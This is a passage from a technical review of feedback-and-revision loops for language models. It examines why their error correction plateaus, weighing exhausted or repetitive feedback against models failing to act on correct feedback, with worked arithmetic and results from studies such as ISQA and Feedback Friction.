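The rankings covered overall quality, so they don't show how many factual errors each round added or removed. The checkers were also least accurate on hallucinations, the type of error that matters most here. They were right about 72% of the time, compared with almost 90% on average across all nine types. A checker that reported a hallucination in every summary would have been right 62% of the time.

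Some studies measure results in a way that cannot show a decline from one round to the next. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) reports the share of mental health support conversations that met a quality threshold after each of up to four revisions. Only conversations that had failed were revised again, so one that had passed could not later fail, and the share could only stay level or rise. The lack of a decline in such results is therefore no evidence that revision is harmless.

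### Slowing down and stopping

A flattening curve doesn't prove that anything is blocking further progress. Suppose a text has ten errors and each round fixes 40% of those that remain. The number left is 6 after one round, then 3.6, 2.2 and 1.3. In general, if each round fixes a share f of the remaining errors and adds none:

errors left after n rounds = errors in the first draft × (1 − f)ⁿ

If a draft starts with ten errors and each round removes 40% of those that remain, the first round removes four errors and the fourth removes fewer than one. The first two rounds remove 64% of the original errors, and with enough rounds the number left would approach zero. In a true plateau, the number of errors settles above zero and further rounds don't reduce it.

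The curve flattens sooner if some errors are easier to fix than others. The first round or two removes most of the easy ones, so hard ones make up a growing share of those left. In the Apollo draft, for example, any encyclopedia would show which ocean the crew came down in, but an error about what the astronauts ate for breakfast might remain after several searches.

The table compares three imaginary loops that each start with ten errors. In the first, every error has a 40% chance of being fixed each round. In the second, five errors have a 70% chance and the other five a 10% chance. In the third, five have an 80% chance and the other five never get fixed.

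| Average errors left after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally hard | 10 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Half easy, half hard | 10 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Half easy, half impossible | 10 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

All three loops look the same after one round. In the second loop, the share of remaining errors that a round fixes falls from 40% to 25% and then to 16%, even though the chance of fixing any particular error never changes. Someone who stopped this loop after three rounds could easily mistake it for one that had plateaued. By round ten, the second loop has fewer than two errors left, while the third still has five.

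*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) provides some direct evidence that models find the easy errors first. In its experiment, language models looked for errors in finished work. One review found an average of 2.64 real errors per item, and adding a second review raised this only to 3.03. False alarms rose much more, from 5.23 to 8.47. The paper's explanation is that the first review had already found the easy errors, and the reviewer then reported doubtful ones because the instructions asked for new findings. The experiment measured only whether models found errors, but a revision loop cannot deliberately fix an error that its checker never finds.

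Measured gains shrink faster than they would if each round corrected the same share of the remaining errors. In the SEPAL results, 27.41% of the first answers were wrong, and the first round reduced this by 6.50 percentage points, correcting about 24% of the errors. Four rounds at that rate would have corrected about 18 points. They actually corrected 7.79 points, not counting any answers that the system corrected and later got wrong again.

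KG-Guard shows a similar pattern. Its five rounds closed about a third of the gap between the first answers and a perfect score, mostly in the first round. If each later round had closed the same share of the remaining gap as the first did, the five rounds would have closed more than half of the original gap. The gains in GIER also shrank faster than they would at a constant rate, where each gain is the same fraction of the one before. The second gain was 65% of the first, the third was 31% of the second, and the fourth was 6% of the third.

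So the simple arithmetic of shrinking gains isn't enough to explain these results. A mixture of easy and hard errors might explain them, since the curves cover too few rounds to show whether the remaining errors were impossible to fix or just slow to fix. Running more rounds would help settle this, as would tracking individual errors to see whether the hard ones are ever fixed.

An explanation of the plateau has to account for large early gains, a ceiling that leaves many errors in place and, in some cases, a decline. If some errors are harder to fix than others, accuracy can rise quickly at first and then nearly level off, but it falls only if revision introduces new errors. A score can also fall if the evidence or the measurement changes between rounds, as may have happened at the Advanced Photon Source. The balance between these causes probably varies from task to task, since the same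 loop in SEPAL kept improving on BoolQ but got worse on BIG-Bench Hard.

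## First explanation, that the feedback has nothing new to say

The first explanation of the plateau is that most loops run out of new feedback. A source can supply only a limited amount of feedback on a text, and once the reviser has received all of it, further rounds have nothing to add. Suppose the checker for the Apollo 11 draft works from a fixed list of questions about the date of the landing, the names of the astronauts and the length of the walk, but none about where the crew splashed down. The first round or two would correct "five hours", but "Atlantic" would stay in the text however many rounds followed.

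Li and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024 for the plateau in ISQA, their feedback loop for scientific summaries. The models they used date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the argument could apply to any loop with a fixed source of feedback, and ISQA is simple enough for us to check the argument step by step.

### How ISQA produces feedback

ISQA uses two models. One writes the summaries. The other, the feedback model, is a small version of Vicuna with extra training in answering a question about a text and quoting the sentence that supports the answer. The questions come from two existing collections, SciMRC and QASPER, in which people wrote questions about scientific papers and supplied the answers. A round has four steps:

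1. The system draws a random batch of four questions about the paper.
2. The feedback model answers each question using only the current summary, and quotes the sentence in the summary that its answer rests on.
3. The system compares each answer with the reference answer by the words they share. If the overlap is large enough, the quoted sentence goes on a list of facts. Otherwise it goes on a list of non-facts.
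4. The summariser receives the paper and both lists, with an instruction to memorise the facts and rectify the non-facts, and writes a new summary.

The lists carry over from one round to the next, but the summariser gets only the quoted sentences from the old summary, so each round it writes a new summary of the paper instead of editing the last one. The prompt also leaves out the questions and the reference answers. The list of non-facts therefore shows which sentences contain errors, but the summariser has to find the correct facts in the paper.

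In one example, a summary stated that the main purpose of a data set was to create a knowledge base for a dialogue system. The feedback model quoted this sentence when answering a question about the data set's purpose, and the answer didn't match the reference. The next summary gave the purpose as enabling interactive learning, which matches the paper.

Averaged over three summarisers, the QAGS score on SciMRC rose from 54.0% to 60.6%, and the QuestEval score from 28.7% to 33.0%. On QASPER, the gains were 5.3 and 3.2 points. In the human evaluation, Llama 2 wrote summaries of about five sentences each, and the share of factual sentences rose from 79% to 90%. The feedback therefore reduced the number of wrong sentences from roughly one per summary to one in every two summaries.

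The gains depended on the quality of the questions. Li and colleagues also ran the loop with questions that another model had generated from names and terms in the papers. Many were trivial or impossible to understand out of context, such as "What did MS produce?" With these questions, the summariser FLAN-T5 scored 56.6% on QAGS, compared with 61.9% with the human questions and 57.1% with no feedback.

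The scores levelled off at the fourth or fifth step for all three summarisers on both collections. Li and colleagues infer that the summarisers had by then received feedback from every question, so there was no new feedback to improve the summaries.

### The argument and its appeal

This inference rests on three premises:

1. Scores rise only when the reviser receives feedback that it has not had before.
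2. The feedback pool, meaning all the distinct feedback that the source could give on the text, is finite.
3. The loop has used up the pool by about the fifth round.

If all three are true, the gains have to stop at about that point.

If this argument is right, the early gains should be the largest, because everything in the first batch of feedback is new, while later batches partly repeat earlier ones. The argument also fits the fact that three different summarisers levelled off at about the same time. If the summarisers had caused the plateau, the strongest might have kept improving for longer. The cause is more likely to be something all three shared, such as the questions.

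### Gains without new content

The first premise is too strong, because feedback with no specific content also produced gains in ISQA. In one comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the two lists with the same message for every summary, good or bad. It told the summariser that its previous summary was inconsistent with the paper and asked for a new one with fewer errors and more facts.

| Feedback to FLAN-T5 on SciMRC | QAGS | QuestEval |
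|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 28.9% |
| Fixed message | 59.9% | 29.9% |
| Lists of facts and non-facts | 61.9% | 32.4% |

The fixed message produced more than half of the full gain on QAGS and a little over a quarter of the gain on QuestEval. It can help because the summariser receives the paper in every round, and so already has the information it needs to correct its errors. A second attempt with a warning to be careful is enough for it to use some of that information.

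A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) studied pairs of models in which the second revises the first one's answer. To find out how much of the improvement comes from information in the draft, they compared the revised answers with two controls. In one, the second model answered the question without a draft. In the other, they gave it the usual request to review and improve a draft, but the draft was a placeholder with the right format and no real content. The table shows accuracy on 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions.

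| Models | First model alone | Second model alone | Second model with placeholder | Second model with real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite, then GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Gemini Flash | 33.3% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 87.4% |

In the first pair, nearly 15 of the almost 18 points that revision appears to add came from GPT-5-mini answering the question itself. In the second pair, the draft may have made the answers worse. Neither real draft made a statistically significant difference compared with the placeholder.

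The results depended on the task and on which model wrote the draft. In programming, the placeholder alone raised accuracy by 26 points for one pair and 43 for the other, while a real draft from the weaker model was harmful. When the stronger model wrote the draft, its content generally helped the weaker reviser.

Ning and colleagues passed on drafts without any critique, so their figures don't measure the value of external feedback. They show that a second pass can bring a large gain even if the reviser learns nothing from what it receives. In a loop, though, most of this gain should come in the first round, because a third or fourth attempt by the same model with the same information will usually add much less than the second.

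The conclusion therefore still follows from a weaker premise, that gains after the first round or so depend on new content in the feedback. The large gain in round 1 would then have two causes, the new feedback and the second attempt, and neither would add much in later rounds.

An experiment on detecting lies in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often deceive one another, suggests that the content of feedback matters. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 predict which of 915 messages were lies. GPT-4 commented on the predictions, and another run of GPT-4 revised them. The revised predictions had an F1 score for detecting lies 39% higher than GPT-4's unaided predictions, so the gain did not come only from using a stronger model.

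When the reviser received the words "No feedback." in place of a comment, it improved only slightly on GPT-3's predictions. Comments written for other conversations made the results worse. The reviser evidently used the content of comments about the conversation at hand.

A second round of comments and revision made no significant difference, and the average scores fell slightly. Banerjee and colleagues observed that the second set of comments tended to be less informative than the first, as the exhausted-feedback explanation predicts, but they didn't measure how much of the second set was new. The rounds also differed in that GPT-4 was commenting on a weaker model's work in the first and on its own in the second.

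### What a model gains from rereading its own work

If gains depend on new content, a model that revises without any outside feedback should stop improving almost immediately. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tests this by estimating how much information each revision adds about the right answer. Each model answers a question ten times before and after revision, and the gain is:

information gain = log₂(share of correct answers after revision / share before)

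If five of the ten answers were right before revision and eight were right afterwards, the gain is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the share of right answers doesn't change, the gain is zero, and if the share falls, the gain is negative.

In one task, models matched mathematics answers with the reasoning behind them, choosing from four options on each of 709 questions. The gain for all five models was close to zero or slightly negative. Revising an answer was no better than answering again from scratch. GPT-4o, for example, was right 79.2% of the time when it revised and 79.4% when it started again. Newer models gained no more from revision. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after one revision.

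In the paper's five-pass test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised their answers in three ways: by rereading their own answer, by consulting a second answer from the same model, or by consulting an answer from the other model. Consulting the other model helped only when that model was the stronger of the two, and only in the first pass. The other model's answer is a single piece of outside information, so consulting it again adds nothing new.

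The paper acknowledges that the measure depends only on the share of correct answers, so it restates accuracy rather than providing independent evidence about information. A gain of zero shows that answers didn't improve, but not why. The tasks were also limited to multiple-choice mathematics and film ratings, not long factual texts.

There is a theoretical reason to expect an early plateau when a model works alone. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives it for a related case, models that train on data they have generated themselves. Write P for the model, Q for the data it generates and X for what it is trying to learn. If Q depends only on P and random noise, then:

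I(Q; X) ≤ I(P; X)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data cannot contain more information about X than the model already had. Outside data or a reliable check of the results removes this limit, because Q then depends on something other than the model.

By the same reasoning, if a model doesn't contain the information about where Apollo 11 came down, it cannot get it by rereading its draft. But the inequality still allows revision without outside feedback to help, because a first draft may not use all the information in the model. A person who multiplies two large numbers in their head and then works it out on paper gets no new information, but is more likely to get the right answer. This would explain why ChatGPT's score on AmbigNQ rose slightly in CRITIC even when it had to make up the evidence, and why the fixed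 message in ISQA led to a gain.

If the feedback merely lacked new information, scores should stay flat rather than fall. On the second task, which was to rate film reviews from 1 to 10, all five models made errors 8% to 29% larger after revision than when they rated the reviews again from scratch. The instruction to agree or disagree with the earlier rating was partly to blame, since a more neutral prompt reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. Long and colleagues also suggest that models gained nothing from their own feedback on financial questions because they lacked outside information. That may explain why there was no gain, but the losses the researchers measured need a further explanation.

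In another test on the mathematics questions, telling the model only whether its answer was right or wrong raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided revision. Much of the gain came from leaving right answers alone. GPT-4o corrected only a third of its wrong answers, no better than guessing among the remaining three options.

Feedback that only marks an answer "wrong" can still provide new information for several rounds. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, one of which is right, and never repeats an answer marked wrong. Each "wrong" rules out one option, so after three of them only the right answer is left. The same word provides new information each time because it refers to a different answer. How much information feedback can provide therefore depends on how the text changes between rounds as well as on the source of the feedback.

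### When the questions run out

The third premise, that ISQA uses up its feedback by about the fifth round, depends on the number of questions and how the system draws them. The SciMRC papers used in the experiment have about 8 questions each, while QASPER papers have about 3.

According to the published algorithm, each batch is a new random draw from the full set of questions, so the same question can come up again in a later round. If there are m questions and the system draws b of them each time, a given question has a chance of b/m of appearing in any one round. The expected share of questions used at least once after t rounds is therefore:

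share used = 1 − (1 − b/m)ᵗ

The result depends on the batch size. With eight questions and batches of two, the loop would have used only 68% of the questions after four rounds, or all of them if it never repeated a question. The appendix gives the actual batch size as four.

| Share of questions used after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 questions, batches of 2, repeats allowed | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% | 76% |
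| 8 questions, batches of 2, no repeats | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 questions, batches of 4, repeats allowed | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| 8 questions, batches of 4, no repeats | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 questions, all in one batch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For SciMRC, the third row fits Li and colleagues' inference well. The expected number of new questions halves each round, from four to two, one, a half and a quarter. If improvement depended on new questions, it would be rapid at first and hard to detect by the fourth or fifth round, as it was in the experiment.

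The QASPER results do not fit this explanation. A typical QASPER paper has only three questions, so a batch of four covers all of them in the first round. If new questions were the only source of improvement, the scores should have levelled off after one round, but they rose until the fourth or fifth, as they did on SciMRC. Some QASPER papers have more questions and would take longer, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

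The explanation could still hold if we count feedback instead of questions. The feedback model answers from the current summary, which changes each round, so a repeated question can lead to a new quoted sentence. For example, a summary might give the wrong size for a data set in round 1 and a different wrong size in round 2, and the same question could reveal both errors. Repeated questions could therefore have kept the QASPER scores rising.

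But if old questions can still produce new feedback, using every question doesn't mean that the loop has run out of feedback. To find out whether it has, one would have to count the new sentences added to the lists in each round, and Li and colleagues don't report this.

A limit on the prompt could instead explain why the gains level off. According to a footnote, the prompt contained at most eight facts and non-facts, to fit the summarisers' limited input length. Four questions can yield four quoted sentences per round, so if the limit covered both lists together, it could be reached in round 2. If it applied to each list separately, filling both would take at least four rounds. Once the limit was reached, a new sentence could enter the prompt only by replacing an old one.

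The limit was the same for all three summarisers and both collections, so, unlike the number of questions, it could explain why they all levelled off at about the same time. If so, the source could still have provided feedback, but the prompt had no room for it. A third possibility is that the summarisers received the feedback but didn't follow it. Li and colleagues found that some sentences listed as non-facts appeared again in the next summary.

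None of the ISQA runs added fresh questions after the scores levelled off, which would have helped to separate these causes. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) found a comparable result for computer code in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*. On one task, loops stuck at a pass rate of 0.400 reached 1.000 after a diagnosis of the bug, but not after more rounds or generic feedback.

### Empty pools and repetitive ones

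A fixed list of questions eventually runs out. Many checkers don't use one, but their feedback can still repeat itself. FactCorrector, for example, searches the web, which holds far more evidence than any loop will use. If the reviser leaves "Atlantic" in the text, the next round will extract the same claim, write much the same query and probably retrieve the same three pages. The reviser then receives nothing new, although a different query might have found a better page.

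A pool of feedback is empty when the source has already given all the feedback it can on the current text, and repetitive when the source could still give new feedback but mostly repeats what the reviser has already seen. Scores may level off in the same way in both cases, but more rounds may slowly help with a repetitive pool and cannot help with an empty one.

Experiments that run the same checker several times on the same material suggest that repetition is common. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of an automated bug finder on the code of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected bugs. Together they reported 243 different ones, of which only 56 appeared in all ten runs.

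On average, three runs found 76% of the 243 and five runs found 86%. The fourth and fifth runs therefore added about 12 new findings each, and roughly nine in ten of the bugs they reported were repeats. Someone watching only the new findings might conclude that the source was almost exhausted, but the next five runs added another 35 or so. (These are suspected bugs, and more of them doesn't necessarily mean more real ones.)

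Factual checkers can be just as inconsistent. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a single run of the checker caught 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. If a loop stops when such a checker finds nothing more to correct, it may leave many errors that another run would have caught.

Repeated checks can also reach a point where they find almost no new errors, even though most of the errors remain. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that when a model read 110 defective items eight times, a single reading found 10.7% of the defects on average and all eight together found 30.0%. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 31.5%, which would mean that the model could not find more than two thirds of the defects however many times it read the items.

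The paper treats that ceiling as an extrapolation, and it may be too low. Of the 33 defects found, 17 turned up in only one of the eight readings, so the eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points on average. That is more than the 1.5 points the curve predicts for all later readings combined. By the eighth reading, however, the model had also wrongly flagged 16% of the correct items.

The material being checked stayed the same in all these experiments. In a revision loop, each successful correction removes an error that the checker would otherwise have reported again, so more of its comments can address other problems. The repetition should therefore be worst when the reviser fails to act on the feedback.

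If a pool of feedback is repetitive, a different checker may help more than another run of the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares the two options on 150 known errors. Two reviews by the same model found 64 errors, while one review by each of two models found 85. The second model found errors that the first had missed, so the first model's feedback was incomplete.

The two models still found many of the same errors. One found 56 and the other 64, and if their results had been independent, they would have found about 96 different errors between them. Some errors are probably easier than others for any model to find.

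Reviews of scientific papers show the same overlap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI-written reviews found that three AI reviewers of the same paper tended to make much the same criticisms, so the second and third often added little. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that at machine learning conferences, two reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-written shared more of their criticisms than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, although some of the difference may come from similar wording.

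## Second explanation, that the model does not act on the feedback

The second explanation attributes the plateau to the reviser, which may fail to make a change even when the comment calling for it is correct, specific and new. Suppose the Apollo checker reports that the crew came down in the Pacific, and the reviser smooths the sentences but leaves "Atlantic" in the text. The checker then makes the same comment again, and the loop stalls.

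Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this explanation in *Feedback Friction*. To test how models use feedback that is as good as possible, they had it written by a model that already had the correct answer. Scores still levelled off too early.

### Ten rounds with the answer in view

The experiment used nine sets of questions. Two contained mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two tested recall of facts (TriviaQA and PopQA), and three were multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions). The other two were multiplication problems with five-digit numbers, one in decimal and one in base 16. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking.

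When a model answered a question wrongly, it received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Each prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The model revised only wrong answers, so a plateau could not have come from revision turning right answers into wrong ones.

Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback:

- a fixed message that the answer was incorrect, with a request to try again
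- a comment by the same model, written with the correct answer in view and, where one existed, a worked solution
- a comment by GPT-4.1 mini, written from the same material

A filter then masked the answer wherever it appeared in a comment. In multiple-choice questions it masked the letter of the correct option, and in TriviaQA it masked every accepted form of the answer. In decimal multiplication it also masked the partial products, but in base-16 multiplication it left them visible and masked only the final sum.

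The Llama models did better with more detailed feedback. But even with the best feedback, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then flattened below the level that Jiang and colleagues considered attainable. It fell short by 15 to 25 percentage points on AIME 2024, or about five to seven of the 30 problems, and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA.

### Where the ceiling lies

Attainable accuracy is the score a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. It can be below 100% because some comments were misleading and some questions faulty. Estimating it therefore requires judging why each failure persisted.

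Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the exchanges on questions that Claude 3.7 never solved and sort the failures by cause. The table shows the share that o4-mini attributed to resistance, meaning that the feedback was sound but the model did not follow it. It attributed most of the remaining failures to poor feedback.

| Questions | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
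|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

These shares imply a ceiling. If a loop ends with accuracy A, and a share r of the remaining failures comes from resistance, then:

attainable accuracy = A + r × (1 − A)

If r = 1, a model that finishes at 80% could have reached 100%, so resistance accounts for a gap of 20 points. If r = 0.72, the ceiling is 94.4% and the gap is 14.4 points. The size of the gap therefore depends on how well o4-mini sorted the failures. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 96% of its decisions.

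A large share of the failures may be only a small share of the questions. On GPQA, the figures for Claude with extended thinking are 85.7% and 14.3%, or about six sevenths and one seventh, so they may be based on as few as seven unsolved questions.

### Forcing the model to try something else

If a model is stuck on a wrong answer, making its output more random might lead it to a different one. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the two Llama 4 models by starting the temperature, which controls randomness, at 0 and raising it by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied but hardly more accurate.

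They then combined the higher temperature with a filter. The model produced 25 answers per round, and the system discarded any that had already proved wrong and picked one of the rest at random. If none were left, it picked one of the original 25. This clearly improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but accuracy was still below the attainable level on every set of questions.

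GPQA questions have four options, so a model that tried a new option each time would solve every question within four attempts. The models still left some unsolved. Unless the system failed to read some of the answers, the models must sometimes have given 25 answers in a row that the feedback had already ruled out.

### Confidence and resistance

A model might resist feedback because it is confident in its answer. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence in two ways, with different results.

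One measure of the model's confidence is the average probability it gave to each token of its first answer. This measure was good at predicting whether the answer was right but poor at predicting how much feedback would help. On GPQA, the gains were largest when confidence was moderate, and on TriviaQA they rose and fell with no clear pattern as confidence increased.

The other measure is semantic entropy, which depends on how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question many times. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by final answer and calculated:

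H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Fifty identical answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives log 2, or about 0.69. They compared this with the share of initially wrong answers that feedback corrected:

improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

The improvement rate was close to zero when entropy was low and between 0.4 and 0.8 when it was high. The abstract reports only this result, that confident answers are hard to correct.

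The two findings are compatible because the measurements were taken at different times. The token probabilities come from the first answer, before any feedback. The 50 answers were generated later, with the previous answer and the feedback in the prompt. A model that ignores the feedback and repeats its previous answer will have low semantic entropy, so this entropy partly measures resistance to feedback rather than predicting it.

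Other possible explanations for resistance to feedback did no better than token probability. Resistance was no higher on questions about famous people and places than on questions about obscure ones, and it did not consistently increase with the number of reasoning steps in a problem.

### What a masked answer leaves out

Some of what Jiang and colleagues call resistance may come from missing information. If a question asked where Apollo 11 splashed down, the filter would remove the word "Pacific" from the feedback, and the model would have no reference source in which to look up the answer. A second wrong answer would then fit the first explanation.

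One of the paper's examples of resistance has this problem. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback was to consider which cereal was the first target for higher yields, without naming one. Scout chose wheat again. Nothing in the feedback rules out wheat, and wheat is a defensible answer because many histories of the revolution begin with Borlaug's work on it in Mexico.

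The prompt for o4-mini included a category for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published breakdown has no separate entry for them. On TriviaQA, o4-mini classified nearly all the failures as either resistance or poor feedback. Some of the 72% could therefore be knowledge gaps that were labeled as something else.

The objection has limits, though, because masked feedback was surprisingly helpful on recall questions. Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times to see how well it did unaided. The table shows the results for the questions it got right less than 10% of the time.

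| Task | Questions | Right at first attempt | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% |
| GPQA | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 | 5.0% | 73.1% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% |

The model recovered three quarters of the TriviaQA answers from hints alone, about the same proportion as in multiplication, where there is no fact to look up. If masking were the main obstacle, the model should have done much worse on recall questions than on the others. Masking could still account for many of the 30 TriviaQA questions in this group that remained wrong.

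The objection does not apply to several of the tasks. In a multiple-choice question, the model can find the answer by elimination, even if it is told only that it was wrong. In mathematics and multiplication, it can work the answer out. One AIME-style problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Llama 4 Scout assumed that the region was a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. The feedback explained that the boundary consists of slanting lines halfway between the centre and each corner. These lines cut each quarter of the rectangle in half, so the answer is 1/2.

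When asked, Scout replied that it had updated its understanding and correctly repeated the point about slanting lines. Its next attempt again described a smaller region with straight sides and gave 1/4. This was typical. Across all the models and tasks, the model confirmed that the feedback was clear in more than 95% of replies and said it was willing to change in more than 96%.

A model that fails on such tasks may still have accepted the feedback. It can accept that its product of two five-digit numbers is wrong and then make a different arithmetic mistake. This would also explain why the three Llama models failed on different problems. Between them they left 141 five-digit multiplications unsolved, and all three failed on only one of these. Either way, an error stays in the text, but a more capable reviser would help with arithmetic mistakes of this kind, while a reviser that repeats a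 rejected answer needs something to break the repetition.

### Errors that survive an available correction

Loops that give the reviser all the information it needs provide better evidence on factual text. In ISQA, the summariser has the full paper in every round, yet Li and colleagues show a case in which it copied a sentence marked as false into later summaries. They suggest that models handle "this is false" badly because their training includes many instructions to do something and comparatively few that involve negation.

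True sentences on the list of facts also tended to reappear in later summaries, at least in substance. A summariser that reuses whatever is in the prompt would correctly keep the facts but also repeat the non-facts. Li and colleagues give examples instead of counts, so how often this happened is unknown, and their models are now old.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured whether models act on feedback about web links. They gave models a tool that tests whether a link works. If the page is missing, the tool looks for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine, and if it finds none, it labels the link as probably invented. The models answered questions from experts and linked to their sources. They then checked the links with the tool and could replace bad ones over several rounds.

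The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% with GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in a preliminary run with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still dead. The model called the tool and then proposed the same links again, and 48 invented links remained through up to 14 rounds of correction.

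This is hard to blame on the feedback, because a dead link is unambiguous, the tool reported it every time, and the model could have fixed it by deleting the link. The exact size of the difference between the two models is less certain, because Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which is inconsistent with a total of 0.6% for all dead links, including invented ones. A working link also doesn't necessarily support the sentence that cites it.

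### The same draft and the same feedback

Models in a feedback loop are hard to compare because each usually starts from its own draft and so receives different comments. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Feedback Friction*, removed both differences in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They chose requirements that a simple program can check without error, such as an exact word count, particular words in particular positions, or a fixed number of sentences that avoid certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For length, it gave the current count, the target and the number of words to add or cut.

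The same program determined whether the final text had succeeded. The feedback therefore could not be missing or mistaken, and any failure had to come from the reviser. Nineteen models each attempted 480 tasks of each of the three types, with up to eight revisions.

Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks about particular words, most models improved in the early rounds and then leveled off, although they still received a complete and correct list of what was wrong. This is the clearest demonstration that failure to act on feedback can produce a plateau by itself. On length tasks, by contrast, several models were still improving near the eighth revision.

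To rule out better first drafts as an explanation, the researchers had pairs of models revise identical drafts to an exact length. The table shows the share of 240 tasks in which each reviser succeeded.

| Other model | Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, revised by Llama | Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, revised by the other model | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama | Other model's drafts, revised by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
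| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% | 17.1% | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% | 33.8% | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% | 12.9% | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama was far better at revising than Qwen3 14B, a larger model, regardless of which model had written the draft. In single revisions, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in length was zero for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Other models changed the length in the right direction but not by enough, or added words more readily than they cut them.

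In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model repeated an earlier draft character for character. Around half or more of the failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row. A repeated draft produces the same feedback, which makes another repeat likely. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to be solved later.

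To test whether old drafts in the prompt caused the repetition, the researchers deleted them for two models that had begun to repeat themselves, leaving only the current draft and its feedback. The share of runs that stopped repeating at the next step rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but the final success rate rose by only 11 and 5 points. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

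*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* shows that complete and correct feedback doesn't guarantee success, but its failure rates can't be applied to factual errors because its tests didn't involve facts. A model that is bad at counting words may still be able to replace "Atlantic" with "Pacific", which needs no counting.

### Near full marks in four rounds

RefineBench, the checklist test described earlier, suggests the opposite. Lee and colleagues based the checklists on reference answers or official marking criteria, so feedback that lists a failed item can give the model the missing content. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item on its checklist, about ten on average. The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 problems with a passing answer.

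| Model | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 74.8 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 | 70.6 | 87.3 | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 30.1 |

Eleven of the 34 models finished above 90%. Among models with downloadable weights and at least 70 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-R1 did, although the abstract also describes large models with downloadable weights as close to perfect.

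Both this test and *Feedback Friction* included Claude 3.7. It reached 93.3% in this test, where the feedback could state what the answer lacked. The tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that masking made the model look more resistant to feedback than it is.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models only half of the checklist items. The models addressed almost everything on the half they received but still did poorly on the other half. This suggests that these models were limited mostly by missing feedback, as the first explanation predicts.

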